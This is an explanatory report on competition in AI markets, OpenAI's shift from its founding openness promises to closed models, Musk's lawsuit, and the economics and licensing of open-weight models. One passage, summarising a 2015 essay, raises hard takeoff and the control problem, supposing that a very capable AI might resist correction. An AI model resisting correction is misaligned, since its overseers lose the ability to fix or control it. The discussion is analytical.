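Existing products help a company compete in AI, but they are not essential. ChatGPT had none to build on, yet it accounted for 39% of spending on generative AI by the end of 2023. It came first, and users then stayed with it out of habit. Korinek and Vipra add that a flat monthly subscription discourages people from paying for a second chatbot.

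Developers can also favour some customers over others. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4. More recently, Anthropic restricted its Mythos models to selected companies, citing concerns about cybersecurity. The OECD acknowledges that reason but thinks selective access can still give those companies an unfair advantage. A restriction that makes sense for safety can therefore increase concentration in the markets where customers use the model.

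### Why falling costs cut both ways

The cost of any given level of AI performance is falling very quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

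Other measurements of how fast prices are falling give very different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80%, or about fivefold, between January 2024 and April 2026, which is roughly a halving every year. At 13-fold a year, it would have fallen more than 300-fold. Much of the gap is probably because the OECD tracks prices across the market, while Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score. Customers who want the best available model will save much less.

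Falling costs help followers catch up, so no company can profit for long from a model it has already built. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. The price of a given level of performance also falls fastest when that level is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to less than fivefold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new capability, but only briefly.

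Being first is still expensive. The 13-fold figure is for running a model and excludes the cost of developing it. While old capabilities became cheaper, Anthropic's annual compute bill grew to almost a hundred times its 2023 level. A follower can get last year's performance cheaply, but by then the leader is selling something better.

The leaders benefit from falling costs too. In the blog post *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) argues that open models threaten them less than people think, because frontier developers are also making their own models cheaper to run. The o3 example supports this. OpenAI made both the expensive model and its cheap replacement, so a start-up hoping to undercut o3 would have had to undercut the replacement as well.

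Cheaper AI doesn't necessarily reduce total bills. According to Axios, usage was growing faster than costs were falling. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question, so the OECD expects that the effective cost of using AI could rise. This favours companies with plenty of chips, even when each answer costs almost nothing.

### AI that helps to build the next AI

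A better model can also help its developer build the next one, which Korinek and Vipra call the intelligence feedback loop. This loop doesn't require user data, and it could matter more than the data feedback loop if AI does enough of the research.

Suppose a new generation of models normally takes 12 months to develop, but a company one generation ahead needs only 10 because its AI helps more with the work. In five years the leader completes six generations and its competitor five, so a lead of one generation becomes two. The effect would be stronger if the speed-up grew with the lead, and weaker if each generation were harder to develop than the last or if the competitor could copy the leader's methods.

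The loop also depends on who can use the best model. A model that stays inside the company helps only that company, but once the developer sells access through an API, competitors can use the model for research unless the developer forbids or prevents this. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher rose from around $150 a day in July 2026 to roughly $600 by late August. Willison guessed that staff had gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, they had a fairly short head start on the public, about six weeks at most.

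By early October, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, had been doubling about once a month, as Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Heavier use doesn't necessarily mean faster research, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, contains some of the best evidence so far on how much AI is contributing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents completed research tasks without human help:

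| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers.

These are large improvements for seven months, but a success rate of 46% doesn't make research 46% faster. If tasks of two to four hours took up half of all research time, and agents did 46% of them instantly, the total time would fall by 23%, making research about 1.3 times as fast. In practice, people have to check the results, and experiments have to wait for chips. The estimates also come from OpenAI's own staff and cover the tasks they chose to give to agents.

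Epoch AI concluded in October 2026 that AI could not yet automate AI research. AI is probably speeding up research at the leading companies, but nobody has shown that it is widening their lead. Anthropic is benefiting as well as OpenAI. Its *When AI builds itself* describes how staff went from copying short snippets of code out of chatbots to having agents write entire files. If several leaders speed up together, none of them gains on the others, but all of them may pull away from developers with weaker models and fewer chips. Many laboratories had overtaken GPT-4 by late 2024, but this is limited evidence that rivals can still catch up, because it happened before agents did much of the work.

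### Where economists find competition and where they find risk

The OECD finds the most competition among model developers. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of language model developers it tracked rose from 9 to 47, and the number of available models rose from 22 to 453. It also tracks an "AI Economic Frontier", made up of the best model at each price. Over three years, the number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight, and models typically stayed on it for only a few months.

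This is good evidence of competition on price, but the eight developers on the economic frontier don't necessarily have equally capable models. A cheap model of moderate quality is on the frontier if nothing better is available at its price. The OECD itself describes the market as highly oligopolistic, meaning a few companies dominate it.

The OECD is more worried about the markets for chips and cloud computing, and about companies that operate at several levels. A company that owns data centres, models and popular applications can give itself cheaper compute and better placement, even while model prices keep falling. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), a separate study of company data, found that large incumbents often buy AI start-ups. New companies may therefore keep appearing without any becoming a lasting competitor.

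Korinek and Vipra reached a similar conclusion in 2024. They described fierce competition between models, with prices that barely covered the cost of running them, but a chip supply that was close to a monopoly. Their main fear was that low prices would be followed by high concentration, as with the early internet platforms, many of which competed at a loss for years until one or a few survivors could raise their prices.

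Korinek and Vipra differ from the OECD mainly in how much weight they give to user data. The OECD lists data feedback loops among the risks without estimating their size. Korinek and Vipra accept that the loops exist and that large platforms have useful data, but judge that user data is not the main source of improvement in language models. They also think network effects are weaker for language models than for social networks, because one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT. Their judgement fits the record of OpenAI and Anthropic better than the 2015 claim does.

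They propose a different remedy for each barrier. Data sharing would weaken the data feedback loop, and common API standards would make it easier for businesses to switch models. To counter the intelligence feedback loop, they suggest requiring leading developers to share research results and give outsiders prompt access to their best tools, unless this would be unsafe. For compute, they want competition authorities to examine exclusive contracts and investments between cloud companies and developers as closely as mergers.

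## OpenAI's promise to share AI and what it did

OpenAI is now one of the three leading developers of AI, although its founders wanted to prevent any one company from dominating the field. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that somebody was almost certain to develop AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a non-profit through which the technology would belong to the whole world. His message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects correspondence from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and from OpenAI's own blog.

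### What the founders promised in 2015

In its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) strongly encouraged its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and promised to share any patents with the world, but it did not promise to publish everything. Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, saying that any work the group did would be available to everyone (quoted in Slate Star Codex, *Should AI Be Open?*, 2015). How far OpenAI later departed from its promise depends partly on which statement counts as the promise.

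The best-known sentence of OpenAI's announcement exists in two versions. On OpenAI's website today, the founders write that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the text on launch day with the ending "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review quoted that ending from OpenAI's website a day later. But The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), also dated launch day, has the shorter ending. Both versions therefore seem to have circulated from the start, so the difference is poor evidence that OpenAI changed its mind about safety.

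In private, the founders had already planned exceptions to their promise to share AI. In June 2015 Altman proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the right use was not obvious. They would also keep discussing which work to publish. In November he planned bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of anything that might endanger humanity. So the founders never intended to release everything regardless of the danger, and they expected to make these decisions themselves.

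Openness also helped OpenAI recruit. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. The plan to pool data from Tesla and Y Combinator's start-ups also appealed to recruits, and Higginbotham thought Tesla's data might be enough to make a researcher choose OpenAI over Google. But Altman offered the data only to OpenAI's researchers, not to the public, so the plan would have given one more laboratory a private store of data. If data were the main barrier to competing in AI, publishing the code but not the data would have helped outsiders about as little as Google's release of TensorFlow did.

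### Whether many AIs would restrain a few bad actors

Levy asked whether OpenAI would be helping "Dr. Evil" by giving its work away. Altman replied that most people are good and can together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably stop occasional bad actors too. He was more afraid of a single AI far more powerful than any other, because nothing could oppose it if it malfunctioned or fell into the wrong hands. Musk also thought the best defence against misuse was for as many people as possible to have AI.

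The blogger Scott Alexander answered them six days after the launch in *Should AI Be Open?*. He imagines a group in the 1920s that fears one country will monopolise atomic weapons. Its physicists invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, but which destroys half the world unless the builder gets every detail right. The group sends the instructions to every household, which prevents a monopoly, but everyone is dead within a week.

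The essay applies this to a race between a careful developer, who tests an AI for years before running it, and a careless one, who doesn't. The careless developer is faster, so safety depends on the best researchers joining the careful team and gaining a lead. If the careful team publishes its work, it gives that lead away, and the most careless group in the world decides how fast AI advances, because it can always use the latest methods before anyone knows whether they are safe.

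Alexander added two reasons why having many AIs might not help. The first was a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from the level of an animal to far above humans in perhaps a month. He pointed out that evolution took about 20 million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get from there to nuclear weapons. If AI developed as suddenly, there would be no time for many people to acquire AIs of similar strength. The second was the control problem. Altman and Levy both assumed that whoever had a powerful AI could use it, but programs often do what people literally tell them instead of what they mean, and a very capable AI might resist correction.

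He was less worried about monopoly. Microsoft once seemed certain to control computing, and then Apple and Google overtook it. Software is easy to copy, and governments can break up companies that become too powerful. If an AI could defeat a government before the government could react, that would imply a hard takeoff, and openness wouldn't help then either.

Altman's argument works only if the AIs are about equally powerful, do what their owners want, and are about as good at defence as at attack. The essay challenges the first two conditions, but the third matters just as much. If a million people have a powerful AI, one in 10,000 of them tries to cause serious harm, and defenders stop 99% of the attempts, then one of the hundred attempts will succeed. Society can cope with one more fraud, but perhaps not with an engineered pandemic. A single owner with a 1% chance of being malicious looks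 safer, except that nobody could stop that owner. Altman's argument is therefore good for harms that are limited and can be repaired, but much weaker for catastrophes.

*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* also argued that OpenAI's existence pressured Google's DeepMind to race, and that OpenAI made it easier to create more competitors by sharing its results. Some of those competitors might care less about safety than either laboratory.

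Events so far have supported parts of both arguments. Capabilities have risen quickly, but competing developers have mostly stayed within months of each other, which is closer to Altman's picture than to a hard takeoff. But the control problem remains unsolved. Alexander reconsidered his position in August 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He wrote that he had objected to openness because he expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who had them to become a leading laboratory. He hadn't foreseen how much compute training would need. People who download a model today can use it but can't improve on it the way a leading laboratory can. He is now neutral about open weights, though he still expects criminals to misuse them.

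### The emails of January 2016

The essay soon reached OpenAI's leaders. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Musk a link to it and asked for his counter-arguments. According to the messages in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), Hassabis warned that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. He was also the competitor Musk feared most, so he had a competitive reason to want OpenAI to reconsider.

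Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup".

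This exchange took place only three weeks after the launch, so OpenAI did not invent the distinction between sharing benefits and sharing science years later to excuse its secrecy. But the public could hardly have known about the distinction, since Altman had recently told Levy that everything would be available to everyone. Sutskever's remark about recruitment also suggests that researchers were joining partly because of an openness that OpenAI's leaders expected to reduce.

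By March, OpenAI was willing to be somewhat more candid. When Wired's fact-checker asked whether it was giving away all its research, Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, drafted a reply saying that this was the best approach in the short term but might not be later, for example if a technology was dangerous. He wrote that OpenAI would give away all the benefits in every case. On an early mission page, which listed a staff of 60 and so would date from around 2017, OpenAI also promised to distribute the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, as widely as possible. In its founding announcement, it had talked about distributing AI itself.

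### How the cost of compute changed the plan

In February 2016 Sutskever thought that powerful ideas from top people mattered more than large clusters of computers. By June 2017 he had changed his mind, and he explained why in emails that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. A large cluster used to let a laboratory run many experiments at once, but it couldn't make a single large experiment much faster, so a university could compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips to run one experiment about 100 times bigger than a single machine could run in a similar time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger.

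In July he listed what OpenAI needed:

- the best results in the field each year;
- 5,000 graphics chips instead of 600, as soon as possible;
- growth from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020;
- an overwhelming advantage in hardware.

The list did not include user data. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI teams, had around 100,000 graphics chips, more than 160 times as many as OpenAI. The emails are good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders thought was holding them back, because the leaders wrote them before their dispute with Musk reached the courts. However, OpenAI chose which emails to publish.

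The chips for the next year would cost at most about $18 million to buy and run. But Sutskever expected spending to grow exponentially, and thought AGI might require up to $10 billion of hardware, more than 500 times as much. That figure now looks low, since Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends nearly as much in a single quarter.

Donations could not cover such sums. OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion in commitments, but *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. In 2017 its leaders and Musk agreed to create a for-profit company but could not agree on who would control it. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the chief executive's job. OpenAI refused because it thought no individual should have absolute control,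 and Musk left in February 2018. That December he told OpenAI that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately, "or forget it".

The search for compute also changed OpenAI's idea of its role. The July 2017 list included new chips from a start-up called Cerebras, and Sutskever wrote that exclusive access to them could put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI was founded to stop one organisation from getting too far ahead, and within two years it was looking for a way to get far ahead itself. Its leaders could plausibly argue that a laboratory without any hardware advantage would have no influence over how others used AI, though every competitor could argue the same.

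OpenAI wrote some of these changes into its Charter, published in April 2018. It promised to use its influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid concentrating power unduly. It also said it would probably publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns, but share more work on safety, policy and standards. OpenAI promised that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

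In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a profit-making arm under the non-profit's control. OpenAI (2019) again gave compute as the reason, saying it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, supercomputers and talented staff. Unlike an ordinary company, OpenAI LP capped its investors' returns. The cap for the first investors was generous, at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Anything above the caps would belong to the non-profit.

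### What OpenAI released and what it kept

OpenAI's main language models show how its practice changed.

| Model | Released | What outsiders could get |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February to November 2019 | The weights, in stages, starting with a small version |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | A detailed research paper, and use of the model through an API |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Use through ChatGPT and an API, with almost no technical details |
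| gpt-oss | August 2025 | The weights of two models, free to use and modify |
| GPT-6 | September and October 2026 | Use through ChatGPT and an API |

OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to produce spam, fake news and impersonations. It released larger versions over nine months while it watched for misuse, and published the full weights in November 2019 after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the original worry misplaced but said it had led OpenAI to "iterative deployment", in which it releases each new capability gradually and learns from how people use it.

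With GPT-3, OpenAI stopped offering the weights of its best language model. It said it chose an API instead because sales would pay for research, most people didn't have the hardware to run such a large model, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused the model. All three reasons are sensible, but only the last concerns safety, and the first gave OpenAI a lasting incentive to keep its models closed. OpenAI also granted Microsoft a license that included access to the underlying model, which other customers could use only through the API.

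OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data, hardware or training method, citing both competition and safety. This affected even researchers who did not want to run the model, because they could study its answers but could no longer learn how OpenAI had built it. In his 2016 email, Sutskever had predicted that OpenAI would stop sharing the science, but he mentioned safety and recruitment, not protecting a business from competitors.

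Competition later pushed OpenAI toward openness. After DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025, Altman admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on the issue. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that start-ups and developers wanted models they could adapt and run on their own machines with full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, after a delay of some weeks. The larger model can run on one powerful Nvidia chip and the smaller on a good laptop. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) presented them as a way to keep AI from being concentrated in a few hands. It also argued that the country whose models are most widely used will set standards for others, and that open models would help the United States do so. OpenAI had commercial and political reasons for the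 release as well as its original mission, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed to the decision.

OpenAI's gpt-oss was its first open language model since GPT-2. Many reports called it the company's first open model since then, but OpenAI had also released Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches images with text. Whisper is useful to a small newspaper or a hospital, but neither Whisper nor CLIP competed with ChatGPT.

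The new weights revealed little about OpenAI's best models. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, cites the analyst Dylan Patel, who thought OpenAI had deliberately built gpt-oss from components that were already public. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes using the same post-training techniques as for its closed reasoning models, but releasing a model doesn't necessarily reveal the techniques used to train it. OpenAI also chose not to publish comparisons with Chinese open models, so users had to find out elsewhere whether gpt-oss was better.

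In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that check whether messages comply with a safety policy written by the user (OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025)). Both are modified versions of gpt-oss and have the same permissive licence. OpenAI's list of major releases for July to early November 2026 includes GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and several cheaper models, but no open weights.

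OpenAI's public position on open weights is also less clear than that list suggests. On 24 July 2026, Microsoft and many other companies published a letter defending open-weight models against possible American restrictions, and OpenAI later signed it (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The same week, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could become a "dystopian hellscape". A company can oppose both a ban on open models and their dominance without contradiction. That position would also suit OpenAI commercially, since its main products are closed.

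### Who owns OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit structure with a more conventional one. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning a profit-making company that must consider a stated public mission as well as its shareholders. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. OpenAI argued that ordinary shares would make it easier to raise money, and that the Foundation would become one of the best-funded charities in history.

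The change ended the caps on investors' returns. For example, suppose that under the old structure investors and staff were entitled to the first $500 billion of payouts and the non-profit to the rest.

| Total eventually paid out | Non-profit's share with caps | Non-profit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $0 | $104 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
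| $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $520 billion |

The real caps were more complicated, and the Foundation also received a warrant for more shares if their price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. But the basic trade-off is that the Foundation does better under the new structure if OpenAI is an ordinary success, and worse if it becomes as profitable as its founders thought AGI might make it. The caps, like the Windfall Clause, mattered most in the second case.

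The Foundation kept control despite owning only about a quarter of the company, because it can appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI Group. It is less certain whether it could use this power against the wishes of investors and staff, since employees can weaken its control by threatening to leave. When the non-profit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

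### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the founding mission of a charity he had helped fund and had profited from doing so. The defendants denied this. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person advisory jury found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

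The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (The Free Press Journal, 2026). The jury's finding that Musk had sued too late covered the claims against Altman, Brockman, the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026, *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late*). The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so the verdict ended the trial in OpenAI's favour without deciding whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal.

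The trial did make more of the founders' correspondence public, but it is mixed evidence for Musk. It shows that he approved of OpenAI becoming less open and that he himself wanted a profit-making company. But his agreement can't settle whether OpenAI kept its promise to everyone else, because OpenAI addressed its founding announcement to the public, not only to its donors.

### How the record compares with the promise

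OpenAI's main defence is that it gives a very large number of people access to powerful AI. In its March 2024 reply to Musk, it described its free chatbot as a way of fulfilling its mission and gave examples such as Digital Green, which used OpenAI's models to cut the cost of farming advice in Kenya and India a hundredfold. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns to open source roots with new models* (2025) reported that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025. In 2026, OpenAI offered 100,000 academic researchers free access to its most advanced models, and began offering GPT-6 to ChatGPT users worldwide about a month after introducing its strongest version.

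This is an impressive record of democratizing use. Publishing the weights of a huge model wouldn't have helped most of these people, because they couldn't have run it. OpenAI also offered a free service despite needing revenue. But Google and Anthropic have free chatbots too, so people might have had almost as much access if OpenAI had never promised to share AI.

OpenAI has done much less to share AI development than its founders suggested it would. Companies can build applications on its API, and anyone can modify gpt-oss, but outsiders can't modify its best models or learn how it trained them. The reasons changed over time, from fear of misuse to the cost of compute and then to competition. High costs explain why OpenAI sells its models, but they don't fully explain why it stopped publishing their size and training methods. Publishing these details costs very little, but it helps competitors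 catch up, which is what the founders originally wanted.

The gains are harder to judge, because a cheap and useful product benefits people in ways that never appear as profits. A student who learns from a free chatbot gains from AI without owning shares. A charitable foundation owns about a quarter of the company, an unusually large share for a business of this size. But investors and employees own most of the company, and the foundation's directors decide who receives its money.

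OpenAI's record is weakest on governance. It initially planned for five people to settle the difficult questions, and a small group still does. In *Our principles*, Altman wrote that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, not by AI laboratories alone. He also reserved the right to change OpenAI's principles, promising only to be transparent about any changes. OpenAI has consulted the public about its models' behaviour but has not given the public the power to overrule its decisions.

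The American government has begun to take some part in these decisions. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 became the first American frontier model to reach the public through a government review (Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*). A review by an elected government is more democratic than a decision by a company, but most of ChatGPT's users live in other countries and can't vote in American elections.

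The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* objects that the principles focus on giving everyone access and omit a variety of competing providers, so OpenAI can describe itself as decentralising power while remaining at the centre. The objection also applies to Altman's 2015 argument that many AIs would keep each other in check. Hundreds of millions of ChatGPT accounts don't provide that protection, because OpenAI can change or restrict them all on the same day, and a flaw in the model affects everyone who uses it. Competition from Google, Anthropic and the developers of open models provides some of that protection.

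## What releasing a model's weights gives others, and the risks it carries

OpenAI can't change or withdraw the copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded. But a working AI service needs other things besides weights.

| Part | What it is for | Does an open-weight release include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model has learned | Yes |
| Running code | Loads the weights and produces answers | Usually |
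| Training code | Carries out the training | Usually not |
| Training data | Supply the examples the model learns from | Usually not |
| Compute | Runs the model and trains the next one | No |
| User records | Show what people want and where the model fails | No |
| Updates | Fix faults and add newer knowledge | Only if the developer releases another version |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for example, explains the design of the two models in detail but describes their training data only broadly, as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge.

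User records are the most important omission from a weights release for the 2015 claim about data. A chatbot's weights contain some of what its developer learned from earlier users, so releasing them passes on part of that advantage, but it doesn't give others access to new conversations. The developer also gives up some records, because it can't see what people ask a model that runs on their own machines. Whoever runs the model can collect those records instead.

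### What people can do with the weights

A hospital can run gpt-oss on its own computers, so patients' records never have to leave the building. It can also train the model further on its own documents and keep the result. A company can build a product on an open-weight model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, or host the model and sell access to it if the licence allows this. Researchers can measure what happens inside a model as it runs and see the effects of changing it, which an ordinary API doesn't let them do. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, warned that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

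But nobody can reproduce gpt-oss from its weights, or find out from them exactly what OpenAI trained it on. Researchers can sometimes get a model to repeat passages it has memorised, but a passage it doesn't repeat may still have been in the training data. This makes it hard to tell whether a model did well on a test because the questions were in its training data.

The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* points out that anyone who builds on a released model also starts from its developer's choices. OpenAI filtered dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data for gpt-oss, and the models have a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. On a test of general knowledge in 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b scored 84.6% in French but only 62.4% in Yoruba. A Nigerian developer could probably improve the Yoruba score by training the model on more Yoruba text, but couldn't find out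 how much OpenAI had used or what it had left out. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face, so a few developers' choices affect many products.

People who depend on an open-weight model also can't count on a successor, and even if the developer improves the model, existing copies don't update automatically. Mistral noticed that its Large 4 model could make it easier to attack other people's computer systems, and the company plans to strengthen the safeguards over the coming months. According to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026), people who run the model themselves will benefit only if they load a new version.

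### How much hardware a model needs

The weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run the model. Eight bits make one byte, so

memory in gigabytes (GB) = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often store each weight in 16 bits during training and later round it to about 4, which loses some precision but cuts the memory by three-quarters. Gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion weights. At 4 bits each, it needs

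117 × 4 ÷ 8 ≈ 59 GB

and fits on one chip with 80 GB of memory. Large 4, which Mistral describes as having a trillion weights, needs

1,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 500 GB

or at least seven such chips.

These sums leave out some of the memory the model needs. OpenAI rounded most of the weights in gpt-oss-120b to 4.25 bits and kept about 2 billion at higher precision, so the file takes up about 65 GB. That leaves 15 GB of the chip's memory for storing conversations in progress. Based on the published design, a conversation of the maximum length (about 131,000 tokens) should take up roughly 5 GB if the chip uses 16 bits per number. One chip can therefore handle about three very long conversations at once, or many short ones.

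Mistral (2024) says its older Large 2 needs 75 GB of memory at 4 bits, about a fifth more than the weights alone. With the same margin, Large 4 would need 600 GB, or eight 80 GB chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that the compressed version runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips, which are newer and have more memory.

Both gpt-oss-120b and Large 4 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. gpt-oss-120b uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion. This design makes a model faster and cheaper to run but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because the next token may require different weights.

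Running a large model yourself makes financial sense only if you use it a lot. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, eight chips cost about $140,000 a year. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4, so the same money would buy about 180 million output tokens a day through its API, ignoring input charges. Some organisations might still prefer their own machines for privacy or independence, but most would pay someone else to host the model.

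Training takes far more compute. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of H100 time to train gpt-oss-120b, equivalent to running one chip for 240 years, or 1,000 chips for about three months. Even if OpenAI had published all its data and code, few people could have afforded to repeat the training.

### Licences and definitions of openness

A licence determines what people may legally do with a model's weights. Mistral has changed its terms with each of its last three large models. It released Large 2 for research and non-commercial use only. It then released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows almost any use, and Large 4 under a new Mistral licence.

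| Model | Licence | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0, with a usage policy | Very few |
| Mistral Large 2 (2024) | Mistral Research License | No commercial use |
| Mistral Large 3 (2025) | Apache 2.0 | Very few |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | Mistral's own | Companies that sell model hosting need a separate licence for any commercial use |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Moonshot's own | Separate agreement once a corporate group has revenue of $20 million, and very large products must display a credit |

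Under the Large 4 licence, a bank can use the model to search its own documents, and a software company can build it into a specific product feature. A cloud company has to ask Mistral before letting customers send their own requests to the model. Cornelißen notes that the boundary is unclear for products in which customers can type almost anything.

This restriction affects most users, because few organisations have the hardware to run Large 4 and most will use it through a host. Mistral decides which companies can be hosts. Anyone can inspect the weights, but hosts can't freely compete to offer the model at the lowest price. In the G7's terms, Large 4 is therefore "weights available", while gpt-oss has "open weights".

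The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a stricter definition for AI in 2024. Under it, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer has to provide the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer doesn't have to publish data it can't legally share. Some open-source developers consider this too lenient, since a description of the data isn't enough to repeat the training exactly.

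A permissive licence alone doesn't meet this standard. The European Open Source AI Index, which checks models part by part, found that Mistral had released the weights of Mistral Large 3 but no training code or information about the training data. People may do almost anything they like with the weights, but they can't study the code or data used to train the model.

OLMo, a family of language models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is much more open. The institute publishes the weights, the training data, the code and versions of the model saved during training. If researchers suspect that OLMo learned a false belief from a particular website, they can search the data for that site, remove it and train the model again. With gpt-oss, they could only retrain the finished model and hope that this corrected the belief. But so far, the models that outsiders can study most thoroughly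 have not been the most powerful ones. The largest OLMo 3 model, from 2025, had 32 billion weights, about a thirtieth as many as Large 4.

### Whether open models leave power where it was

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* that even a very open model may do little to reduce the power of large technology companies. They accept that open models can be more transparent and easier to reuse. But building and running AI at scale requires compute, data, skilled and low-paid labour, software frameworks and a way to reach customers. A few companies dominate most of these, so people who use open models may still depend on those companies.

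They add that openness can strengthen these companies, much as Stratechery argued about TensorFlow, because what outsiders build is easy to fit into the companies' own products. Companies can also use the good reputation of open-source software to argue against regulation.

The companies that defended open weights in July 2026 fit this description fairly well. The signatories of Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) include Nvidia and AMD, which sell AI chips, and Amazon and Google, which rent them out. Every open model needs chips, so these companies can profit from a model they didn't train. Their support is therefore poor evidence that open weights threaten them, though their arguments may still be right.

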